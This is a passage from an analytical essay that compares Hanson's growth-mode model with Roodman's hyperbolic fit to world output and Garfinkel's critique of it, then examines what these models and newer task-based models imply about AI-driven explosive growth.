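There is little evidence for the hunting mode. It is roughly a line between two population estimates, ten thousand people and, two million years later, the four million of 10,000 BCE. That growth takes about 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, which is the fitted value. The earlier estimate comes from the genetic evidence that Roodman rejected.

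The preferred version also fits recent growth poorly. It puts the world only halfway into the industrial mode in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.7% a year by then, still rising towards nearly 12%. Output has grown by about 3% a year since 2019, or perhaps 3.7% if De Long's allowance for new goods continued at the same pace. The four-term sum is closer, predicting 4.7%. Christiano pointed out in his reply to Garfinkel that neither Hanson's model nor the hyperbola predicts the slowdown of recent decades.

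### The forecast of a new mode

Hanson then asked when the next mode might arrive and how fast it would be. He assumed that the amount output grows within a mode and the speedup from one mode to the next would follow the same distributions as in earlier transitions.

In the CES version of Hanson's model, the farming economy grew about 240 times as fast as the hunting economy, and industry grew about 150 times as fast as farming. For a third comparison, Hanson used the size of the largest brain on Earth, which doubled roughly every 34 million years over the last 550 million. The hunting economy grew about 150 times as fast. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by the three ratios gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, which Hanson calls "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

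The precision depends on using the CES version. The four-term sum fits the same data almost equally well, but with it the same method gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The dates are even less precise. Hanson obtained ten possible dates for the next transition, from 1963 to 2162, depending on the version and on what he assumed to be constant across modes. Three of those dates had passed before he wrote.

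The estimate also changed between drafts. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message announcing an early version, Hanson (1998) gave a doubling time between one month and four years. In the final abstract, he gives a shorter doubling time, measured in days, but is more cautious about the evidence, writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" it. Karnofsky is similarly cautious in Cold Takes. He sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern and treats Hanson's extrapolation as a best guess in case they do.

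Hanson built his model from exponential growth modes, but Roodman points out that a continuing series of such modes would still lead to a singularity. If each mode lasts eight doublings and is 150 times as fast as the one before, then eight doublings at 6.3 years each take 50 years, the next eight take four months, and the eight after that take less than a day. Even with infinitely many modes, the total time is finite, as it is for hyperbolic growth.

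Hanson's modes also imply an average scale effect. In the CES version, growth rates doubled about 15 times over the two economic transitions, while output doubled about 16.5 times within the hunting and farming modes, so B averages about 0.9. In the four-term version it averages about 0.7. Both are above Roodman's 0.55, so although growth rates rise in steps in Hanson's history, on average they rise with output at least as steeply as on Roodman's curve. Hanson expected physical limits to stop this rise within a few decades of the next mode.

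### Garfinkel's case

Garfinkel's alternative is looser than Hanson's. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* and the discussion below it, he compares two accounts of the Industrial Revolution. In one, growth followed the same rules from the start of farming until the twentieth century, and sped up because there were more people to have ideas. In the other, a barrier fell or a new feedback began, and growth moved to a much higher rate within a few centuries. Both accounts predict fast growth after 1800, but only the first predicts that growth was already speeding up before then, so Garfinkel concentrates on the earlier data.

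He fitted the growth equation to population figures from 10,000 BCE onwards, adding one observation at a time. B did not become significantly greater than zero until about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for B ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth and excludes Kremer's value of 1.

The result is sensitive to weighting. When Garfinkel weighted each observation by the length of its interval, B was significantly above zero for most of the span. But that depended mainly on the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, and without it B was again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution. He has little confidence in any of these regressions because he regards many of the figures as close to armchair guesses. The confidence interval for B also includes values that imply considerable acceleration, so failing to find B above zero does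 not show that it was zero.

Kremer's main regression covers the whole record, including the last three centuries, and Garfinkel argues that any lasting rise in the growth rate will produce a positive B in that regression. Suppose population did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew at exactly 2% a year. The larger populations would all belong to the fast period, so size would predict growth in the regression, even though growth never responded to size within either period.

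Garfinkel also drew on radiocarbon studies. Most of their graphs show large bursts of population growth within a short period, which the researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming in that region. In many places the population then stayed flat or fell. Average growth over the few thousand years around a burst was about as fast as the usual estimates for 1 CE to 1500, so there is little sign that the growth rate rose steadily between the two periods. He read these patterns off published graphs and did not fit a model to them.

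Among the alternatives to a hyperbola, he thinks the most likely is that growth in each earlier era was irregular and stayed under a rough ceiling. He considers Hanson's clean exponentials less likely. Farming societies had surges and collapses, but they depended on plants for nearly all their energy, including food, fodder and firewood, and on a limited supply of fertile land. Coal and oil removed much of that constraint. Foragers had a lower ceiling than farmers because people who keep moving can't accumulate much capital.

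Garfinkel also compares individual countries. Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions of the Industrial Revolution, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people, made almost no technological progress in the same period. More recently, South Korea's growth rate has been perhaps ten times North Korea's for long stretches, a difference that population can't explain. If bad institutions can hold a modern country back that much, similar barriers could have held back every country before 1700.

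This evidence counts against population as the main explanation of where and when growth took off, but less against a noisy hyperbolic model of world growth. Christiano replied that a gap of a few centuries between Europe and China is ordinary noise on a scale of ten thousand years, and that he would expect China to have industrialised eventually. Garfinkel claims only that the two accounts are at least comparably plausible.

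### The replies

In the same discussion, Roodman first objects that Garfinkel tested the wrong value of B. Any B above zero leads to infinite output, so evidence against Kremer's value of 1 does not count against a singularity. Garfinkel agreed that B above zero is the more important hypothesis. He had started with B = 1 and only partly revised the paper, and the radiocarbon graphs were too crude to distinguish a B of zero from a positive B much smaller than 1.

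Roodman also objected that Garfinkel had no explicit model of the errors, and so no clear test. Garfinkel accepted this too, and said that, given accurate data, he would call the record consistent with hyperbolic growth only if the estimate of B for 5000 BCE to 1700 was not significantly below 0.5. The upper end of his own interval for B is about 0.5, so the unreliable data he had were borderline by this criterion.

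Roodman thinks the criticism of Kremer goes too far, because Kremer checked whether his errors were independent. In the example with a jump in 1700, a fitted power law would predict ever faster growth as population rose, while actual growth stayed at 2%. The errors would drift steadily downwards, and a test for independence could detect the drift. But Roodman's own preferred fit fails such a test.

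He accepts that growth may well be episodic, and thinks there is a significant chance that the episodes are all over. But he has seen no simple set of equations that keeps producing new ones. Economists have models of a single transition. In one common type, Roodman explains, people divide a resource between two kinds of production, such as farming and manufacturing, and a gradual rise in manufacturing productivity eventually leads them to shift the resource to manufacturing. A slow trend can cause a fairly sudden change in this model, but the model has no mechanism for producing another.

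Taken literally, Hanson's sum has the opposite problem, because every future mode must already exist at the start. The fitted industrial economy amounted to a few billion subsistence incomes in 1903 and doubled every 15 years. Extrapolated backwards, it falls below one person's subsistence income in the fifteenth century, so before then it is smaller than any economy that could have existed.

Christiano objects that three exponentials use many more parameters than Roodman's four, so they should fit much better. He thinks they fit the data after 1500 terribly, because growth rose over several centuries rather than jumping. He also suspects that people take the three-stage model seriously mainly because of folklore about revolutions, which is hard to reconcile with Garfinkel's distrust of everything else said about ancient growth. Garfinkel replied that nobody should expect a transition to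 look like the sum of two exponentials, especially for the whole world, since industry spread unevenly. Maize and potatoes from the Americas also raised population after 1500, which he considers something of a fluke.

Much of the disagreement is about how to weight the evidence. Christiano expects growth to change on a timescale set by the current doubling time, so he gives each doubling equal weight. Garfinkel's unweighted regressions give equal weight to each observation, and his weighted ones to each year. In Roodman's series, the period since 1500 covers 4% of the years since 10,000 BCE but just over half of the doublings. Counting doublings therefore makes the uncertain ancient record matter less, which helps Christiano's case. But it also makes the recent slowdown matter more, because about a fifth of the doublings have happened since 1960. Christiano grants that decades of stagnation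 should raise the probability of further stagnation.

### Correlated shocks

In the same debate, Christiano also concluded from that failure that a model with independent shocks must understate how widely growth histories can vary, because slow doublings tend to follow slow ones.

Supporters of the two readings debated this again online in March 2022. A defender of growth regimes saw the long runs of errors in Roodman's fit as evidence of a break. A defender of the hyperbola accepted the runs but attributed them to ordinary persistence, since good institutions and periods of easy technological progress last for decades. On this view, adding one parameter for how long luck lasts would fix Roodman's model, and Hanson's model avoids such runs mostly because it has eight parameters with which to fit them.

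The two explanations overlap, because a lucky period that lasted for centuries would look exactly like a growth regime. The remaining difference is that changes between regimes are few and large.

British figures raised in that exchange fit neither side's view perfectly. Output grew by about 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, which was already fast for a farming society, and then by about 2% a year until the early twentieth century. Growth also rose within the later period. The defender of the regimes view conceded that the change looked more gradual than he had thought.

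The two sides disagreed about what a fair test would be. The defender of the hyperbola proposed refitting both models every hundred years and scoring their forecasts for the next hundred, and expected the hyperbola to forecast better. The other side replied that a model could do well on ordinary centuries and still be useless for predicting sudden acceleration. A better question would be whether output will grow more than eightfold in the time its last doubling took. But that has happened only once or twice in history, which is too few cases to score forecasts on.

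### Scoring the two models

To compare the models properly, a researcher would first have to write each as a probability distribution over histories. Roodman's diffusion already is one, though it would need to account for persistent shocks and errors in the data. Hanson's model is a curve that leaves the data's deviations from it unexplained. A stochastic version would need a growth rate and a shock size for each regime, a probability that a new regime begins, and a distribution for how much faster the new regime grows.

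The next step is to penalise extra parameters, which Bayesian methods do by averaging the probability of the data over all the parameter values that seemed reasonable beforehand. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible histories, leaving less for the one that happened. A common approximation (the Bayesian information criterion) requires each extra parameter to make the data more probable by a factor of √n, where n is the number of observations.

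With Hanson's 54 observations, the penalty for six extra parameters is a factor of 54³, or about 160,000. If his errors were independent, this would be far too small to favor his hyperbola, because cutting the average error from 10% to 1.8% would make the data about 10^40 times more probable. But he found swings around his curve that last 500 to 1,500 years, so the errors are not independent and this calculation counts each swing many times. His hyperbola also had no random shocks feeding back into growth. Counting parameters therefore settles little until both models treat shocks in the same way.

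Finally, each model should forecast data that were not used to fit it. The researcher fits the model to the data up to some date, records the probability it assigns to the next observation, then moves the date forward and repeats. The product of these probabilities is the model's score, and the ratio of two models' scores measures how strongly the data support one over the other.

Hanson tested his models' forecasts by refitting them to data ending in 1900. The four-term sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and in his series it grew 37-fold. His preferred CES version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry in 2060. The four-term sum's forecast is impressive, but it is a single result, and Hanson reports no equivalent test of the hyperbola. Roodman tests a single accelerating process by refitting his model at successive dates, but he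 uses a different series and does not test a competing model.

A rough comparison for recent decades illustrates the scoring. It compares Roodman's preferred fit with a regime of steady growth that began in 1950, in which each decade's growth is a draw from a single normal distribution. The mean and spread of that distribution are estimated only from the earlier decades.

| Period | How many times as probable under steady growth |
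|---|---|
| 1980–1990 | 0.7 |
| 1990–2000 | 1.6 |
| 2000–2010 | 3.5 |
| 2010–2019 | 5 |

Multiplied together, these favour steady growth by a factor of about 20, even though the diffusion's parameters were fitted to data that include these decades. But the starting date of 1950 was also chosen with hindsight. A forecaster in 1900 would have had to allow for a break at any time and of any size, and spreading probability over those possibilities could easily erase that advantage. Much of the advantage again arises because the diffusion overstates the size of modern shocks.

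Nobody appears to have done the full comparison on GWP. Economists have made a similar comparison for total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital). In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compare exponential growth with additive growth, in which productivity rises by about the same absolute amount each year. In the growth equation, exponential growth means B = 0 and additive growth means B = −1. They score each model on its ten-year-ahead forecasts, using American data from 1890 to 2022.

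Additive growth is the better-supported model, with a probability close to one by 2022, even when the trend is allowed to break at estimated dates. This result is about productivity in rich countries, so it is not direct evidence about total output over millennia. How slowly the data distinguished the two models is more relevant here. The data up to 1960 were inconclusive, partly because neither model could predict a jump in the 1930s. If seventy years of mostly annual figures could not separate those two models, Roodman's 35 steps, many of them based on guesses, are unlikely to separate a single noisy hyperbolic process from a series of noisy growth regimes.

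### How many regime changes there are to learn from

Researchers who look for breaks disagree on how many there were. Hanson counts two or three. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that yearly productivity gains stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930, which splits the industrial era into several regimes.

Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* combines both readings. It finds that population growth was already accelerating before a change of regime around 1700. If the earlier pattern had continued, population would have reached infinity in 3130 instead of 2030. So growth could have accelerated within a regime and also changed regime, in which case the change affects the explosion date more than the earlier acceleration does. However, the paper's early data are interpolated figures from HYDE.

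In a recent fit to a single region, growth changes more abruptly. *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026) fits two exponentials with one changepoint to the population of northern South America. The growth rate was about 0.8% a century for some nine thousand years, then rose about thirteenfold around 1600 BCE (95% range 8- to 22-fold). This model would show an abrupt change even if growth had sped up gradually, so the estimate is better evidence for the size of the rise than for its suddenness.

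Regional records of this kind could still help, because people took up farming independently in several parts of the world. Roodman says the radiocarbon studies are his favourite part of Garfinkel's paper because they suggest distinct accelerations in different regions. Industry spread from one place, so there are no comparable independent cases of industrialization to study.

For the world as a whole, two past regime changes are too few to estimate the chance of another precisely. Suppose changes arrive at random at a constant rate per doubling of output, and that farming and industry are the only two in the 15.5 doublings since 10,000 BCE. The best estimate is then a 32% chance of another change within three doublings, which would take about 70 years at 3% growth. The 95% range for the underlying rate implies a chance between 5% and 75%. Counting a third past change moves that range to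 between 11% and 82%.

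## What the fits imply about AI and a growth explosion

Output can't become infinite, so the 2047 forecast is useful only if it can still be informative about what will happen instead. Johansen and Sornette (2001) argue in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that it can. They treat a singularity, the point at which a curve becomes infinite, as a mathematical idealisation that indicates where a model stops being valid and a change of regime is coming. Their example is a coin spinning to rest on a table. In the ideal equation, the coin completes infinitely many rotations in a finite time, but in reality air drag and contact with the table dominate near the end and stop it abruptly.

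Johansen and Sornette (2001) fitted accelerating curves to world population, world output and stock-market indices, and concluded that all three pointed to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. Population growth had peaked in 1970, about 80 years before that date. Because 80 years is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied, they interpreted the slowdown as friction near the end of the process and thought the transition might already have begun.

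The date is less certain than the ten-year margin suggests, because that margin comes from refitting the population curve to slightly different samples and leaves out the sample ending in 1970, which gave a clearly different result. The interpretation is also hard to test, because faster growth would count as an approach to the singularity and slower growth as the start of the transition. Johansen and Sornette describe very different possibilities for the new regime: a severe recession on a depleted planet, a knowledge-based society in balance with nature, and the colonisation of other planets, followed by another singularity centuries later.

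### What could stop the explosion

Roodman accepts their view of singularities and looks for the neglected factors that might take over. The first of the three he finds is time. His equation assumes that people reinvest output continuously and that inventions spread at once. He thinks this may be accurate enough when growth is 1% a year but perhaps not at 1% an hour. In the smooth equation with his preferred parameters, such rates appear only late in the process.

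| Growth rate | Time left before the explosion | Output compared with 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 6 years | 13 times |
| 1% a day | 6 months | about 1,200 times |
| 1% an hour | 1 week | about 400,000 times |

Roodman concedes that if the equation failed only once growth reached 1% an hour, output would never become infinite, but the economy would already have grown 400,000-fold. He doesn't dismiss such growth outright, since machines that could plan and act as well as people would open up major new kinds of production. But power stations and factories take years to build, so delays might well matter before growth reached even the first row.

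The second factor is how people choose to divide output between consumption and each kind of investment. The model fixes the rules for this choice. Roodman considers this fairly harmless in an economy that is settling into steady growth, but people would surely change their plans if growth kept doubling.

The third is physics. Production needs usable energy, and the flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior effectively caps what an economy on this planet can produce. Standard growth models leave out this limit because production in them doesn't use up its inputs. Machines in these models, for example, wear out at a fixed rate however hard people run them.

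### From explosion to collapse

Roodman tested a crude version of the physical limit in his model with several inputs. Natural resources had been fixed at 1. He now let them regrow by 0.1% a year and made production deplete them:

yearly change in resources = 0.001 × resources − 0.01 × output

All other settings were the same as in the run that exploded around 1800. At the starting values, output is about 0.004, so resources regrow about 26 times as fast as the economy uses them. Resources accumulate slowly, and the takeoff comes about a thousand years earlier as a result. As output shoots up, depletion overtakes regrowth, resources plummet, and output falls to zero.

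The collapse is sudden partly because resources have an exponent of only 0.1. Using up half of them lowers output by 7%, and using up 90% lowers it by 21%, so growth in the other inputs can offset the loss until resources are almost gone. When they run out, output falls to zero because the model multiplies the inputs together.

Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic, mainly because people would respond to the shortage. He uses it to answer those who reject accelerating-growth models because they predict infinity. Here the same feedback loop produces a finite peak and a crash, so the infinity comes from a simplification and isn't a reason to dismiss such models. He concludes that the human system is unstable and could speed up greatly or destroy itself, with pandemics, nuclear winter and AI among the possible causes of collapse.

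The argument for instability in both directions is theoretical. The depletion rate of 0.01 was not estimated from data, and the equation fitted to GWP contains nothing that could make a large economy collapse. Starting from 2019, the equation makes an explosion practically certain. The fit can therefore support the claim that growth might accelerate, but the warning about collapse depends on the simulation and on what we know about particular risks.

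### Turning explosion dates into AI dates

Roodman regards AI as the most plausible cause of a great increase in output. One might therefore use the projected explosion date as a rough forecast of when AI will arrive, but this assumes that growth is about to explode and that only AI could make it do so.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used Roodman's projections to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. He took his definition from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who defined it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. On that definition, the economy would more than double within four years of the software's arrival. Kokotajlo measured Roodman's published graph with a ruler and found that output on the median path doubles between about 2037 and 2040, which puts transformative AI around 2037.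 From the faster paths he inferred a 10% chance by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030, though he said he may have done so too hastily.

He advised against relying on these dates because Cotra's forecast used more relevant information about AI, and because Roodman's model had underestimated growth before 1970 and overestimated it afterwards. He thought anyone who used the model anyway should move the median date considerably later and widen the range. But he found it useful for answering people who say that transformative AI would contradict all historical experience.

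Davidson used the long-run record in much the same way in his 2021 report. Cotra had put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether economics gave strong reasons to reject such high figures, as it would if growth were almost certain to stay near 3%. He gave three arguments that explosive growth by 2100 is possible:

- In models where growth comes from ideas, the loop that accelerated growth before about 1880 could start again with AI systems in place of people.
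- Many models designed for the recent period of steady growth also predict explosive growth once machines can do nearly all the work of people.
- Growth has increased greatly in the past, and 120 steady years are too few to rule out another increase, even for someone who trusts no particular theory.

Only the first and third depend on the long-run record, and neither requires an explosion date. The second doesn't depend on estimates of output before 1900. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is highly plausible.

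### If AI restores the feedback loop

Davidson's main objection to the shortcut is that Roodman's equation assumes the loop is already working, although the demographic transition broke the link from output to population. AI systems that could replace workers and researchers would restore the link, because an economy with more output could build and run more of them. We may then learn something from the fit about growth after such systems exist, but not about when they will arrive, because a model that assumes a working loop contains no information about when the loop will restart.

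Roodman estimates the returns parameter φ at about −3 for the modern United States. In his example economy, that value is too low to sustain acceleration if population grows independently of output, but high enough if population responds to output. AI workers could therefore restart acceleration in that economy by making the workforce respond to output, even if the returns to research did not improve.

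In the historical equation, the time left before the explosion is 1/(B × g), so the time growth takes to rise from one rate to another is the difference between the two values of 1/(B × g). The table uses this to estimate how long growth would take to reach 30% a year once AI had restored the loop.

| Scale effect B | Years from 3% growth to 30% | Years from 7% growth to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 150 | 55 |
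| 0.55 | 55 | 20 |
| 1 | 30 | 11 |

The middle row uses Roodman's preferred estimate of B, and the first row uses a value close to what a φ of −3 would imply. The 3% column starts from roughly today's growth rate, and the 7% column starts from the rate the fitted model gives for an economy the size of 2019's. Davidson thinks the higher rate may be a better guide to how fast the world could grow if its workforce were as large as its output could support, which AI might bring about. Even starting from 7%, the historical scale effect implies two decades between the arrival of such AI and explosive growth.

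These waiting times also assume that the new loop runs at the same pace as the old one, which is doubtful. A child takes about twenty years to become a worker, while people can copy a trained AI system as soon as they have the chips to run it. AI systems can become more capable as well as more numerous. Davidson lists other unknowns, such as what it costs to sustain an AI mind compared with a human one, whether returns to research would diminish differently, and whether people would be willing to hand over their work. Nobody can estimate these from a GWP series. If the new loop ran much faster than the old one, the acceleration would look more like Hanson's next growth mode than a continuation of Roodman's curve.

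There may also be several AI feedback loops running at different speeds. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* distinguishes three, which work through better software, better chip technology and greater chip production. It puts the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating AI progress on its own at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production most resembles the old link between output and population, because it turns economic output into additional workers. The software loop could be much faster, because it could run without new factories. The probabilities are judgements about AI progress, which could accelerate for some time without much effect on GWP.

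### Benjamin Jones's objections

The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's report and thought growth of 30% a year very unlikely. He objected first to the argument that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and so might do so again. The ratio depends on a poorly known starting point. If ancient growth was 0.03%, the increase was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. He argued that history reliably shows that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

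Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out growth of 3%. He also suggested counting only growth rates that societies had sustained over several doublings of output, which would exclude arbitrarily low starting points. The reply is a fair defence of keeping an open mind, but it doesn't make another tenfold rise likely. Davidson said he was less inclined to rely on the ratio after reading the objection.

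Jones then considered 30% annual growth in income per person, which would double incomes about every two and a half years and make them roughly a thousand times higher after 25 years. American incomes today are about 100 times the level needed to avoid starvation, so those 25 years would have to multiply incomes by about ten times as much as all previous history has. The owners of existing equipment, and workers skilled in using it, would have strong reasons to resist being made obsolete so quickly.

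Davidson answered that some people already consume more than $1 million a year, about a hundred times the world average. Raising everyone to that level in 18 years would require 30% annual growth, but he argued that it would not require a great change in infrastructure. His claim about infrastructure is hard to accept, because much of what a million dollars buys is land, large buildings and other people's time. He was more persuasive about services such as medical advice, teaching and software, where copies of one expert system could serve everyone.

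Jones's most important objection concerned bottlenecks. As an economy gets very good at some tasks, its growth depends more and more on the others. In 2018, an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of American GDP to a couple of percent, because food became cheap and people spent their money on other things. Computing power has become cheaper by more than 30% a year for decades without any acceleration in overall growth. Self-driving cars would save labour, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster. Research has bottlenecks too, since an AI system that needed a larger particle accelerator to test a theory would have to wait for someone to build it.

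A single equation for GWP can't represent this process because it includes only total output, not the tasks that limit it. Growth models from 2025 and 2026 do represent tasks, and their results depend largely on how strong the bottlenecks are.

### Weak links in the newer models

Charles Jones, whose research equation Kremer adopted, is the first author of *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). The paper models production as many tasks, each done by people or machines. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even with unlimited amounts of some tasks, the scarce ones limit total output. The paper calls these scarce tasks weak links.

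Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, while everything else stays the same. Output then rises by the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies this to software, which is 2% of GDP, and to all work that people could do remotely on a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at about a third of GDP.

| Elasticity σ | Rise in GDP from unlimited software | Rise in GDP from unlimited cognitive work |
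|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

Roodman's model with several inputs uses a σ of exactly 1, so a fixed stock of natural resources slows growth without preventing the explosion. With a lower σ, fixed resources would limit what capital, population and education could add at any given level of technology. Growth could then accelerate indefinitely only if φ were above zero, but his example sets φ at −0.5.

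Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 and let machines take over tasks gradually, in research as well as in production. Everything then depends on how fast machines improve and on whether some tasks always need people. They try two rates of improvement based on American data:

| | Machines improve as in private business since 1950 | Machines improve as in the computer sector since 1987 |
|---|---|---|
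| Yearly improvement, compared with people | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Strength of feedback, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |

Φ combines the returns to research, the rate at which ideas improve machines, and the share of income that goes to capital. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth explodes when Φ is above 1. Below 1, it settles at

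long-run growth = Φ × population growth/(1 − Φ)

With population growing at 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives 19% growth in the very long run, while a Φ of 0.9 gives 9%. The private-business estimate is so close to the threshold that a small error in it could change the model's prediction from steady growth to an explosion. In the computer-sector case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If such tasks remain, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which the paper assumes is 0.5% a year.

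In the private-business case, the paths with and without a permanent human bottleneck are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Decades of new growth data might therefore not be enough to tell which path the economy was on.

The inputs are uncertain too. Jones and Tonetti call their measure of past automation "heroic", because they got it by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, machines' lead over people in private business could be as small as 0.1 points a year. They label the draft preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts their fastest scenario at 13% growth by 2040. It argues that automation will come sooner than they assume, and expects growth of at least 30% by that year.

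In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that growth can't accelerate much until machines have removed the vast majority of weak links. He adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while making its dangers arrive sooner, since damage to a single link can do great harm. Roodman's collapse scenario is an extreme case, in which natural resources are the link that fails.

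### Assumptions that produce acceleration

Growth accelerates faster in other models that start with more automation or assume stronger feedback. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors that improve one another's technology, while higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it if tasks are automated fast enough.

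The six years begin once software research is fully automated, whereas Jones and Tonetti's 2060 date includes the time needed to automate tasks. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. But they still differ on how quickly people and firms will remove the remaining bottlenecks, and past growth rates provide little evidence about that.

Trammell and Korinek review the theory and find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines. Automated research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it. Fully automating production is a more demanding condition than automating research, since producing all goods and services includes physical work.

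*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, comes closest to including the three factors Roodman left out. Investment in AI increases effective computing power, which determines how many tasks AI can do and how well. More capable AI raises output, part of which pays for more AI. A planner chooses how much to consume and invest, adjustment costs limit how fast the economy can add computers and other capital, and users can include a resource in fixed supply. These features correspond to Roodman's missing factors. Users can also change how easily AI replaces human work and how much computing power full automation requires, so the model is better suited to comparing assumptions than to producing a single forecast.

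None of these models depends on Roodman's estimate of B or his explosion date. Jones and Tonetti use American data since 1950, and Davidson and colleagues base their simulation on recent AI trends. *GATE* leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, which was the only kind for almost all of the period Roodman studied. Like Roodman's work, the models include the idea that output can fund more of whatever produces ideas, but the strength of that feedback with AI depends on quantities that the historical GWP series doesn't measure.
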